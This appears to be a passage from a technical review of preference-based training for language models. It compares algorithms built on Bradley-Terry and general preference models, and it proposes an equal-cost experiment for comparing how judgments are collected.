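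A second algorithm first draws both responses from the exploration policy, then fits the preference model once and commits to the resulting equilibrium. Its bound has no powers of d except those hidden in C, and depends instead on the number of two-number blocks needed to describe the preferences. The algorithm suits a developer who collects all the judgments in one batch. Lee and colleagues ran only preliminary numerical experiments, so they show no gain in answer quality that could be attributed to cycles, fresh data or the evaluator.

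### A comparison at equal cost

None of these papers varies the target while holding the number of judgments fixed. Zhang and colleagues come closest in their comparison of judges, where they trained the Bradley-Terry and general preference models on the same set of about 80,000 pairs. Self-play on a Bradley-Terry judge moves toward the highest-scoring response, while self-play on a general preference model can move toward a lottery. The experiment therefore varies the target to some extent, but not which pairs the overseers saw.

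A direct test would use a separate query rule for each target, collect the same number of judgments on the same prompts under each rule, and train the same starting model on each set of judgments. New overseers would have to compare the resulting policies with one another and with new responses chosen to beat them, since testing against a fixed opponent favors the policy that does best against that opponent. They would also have to rate each response on its own, because win rates alone don't show how satisfied people are.
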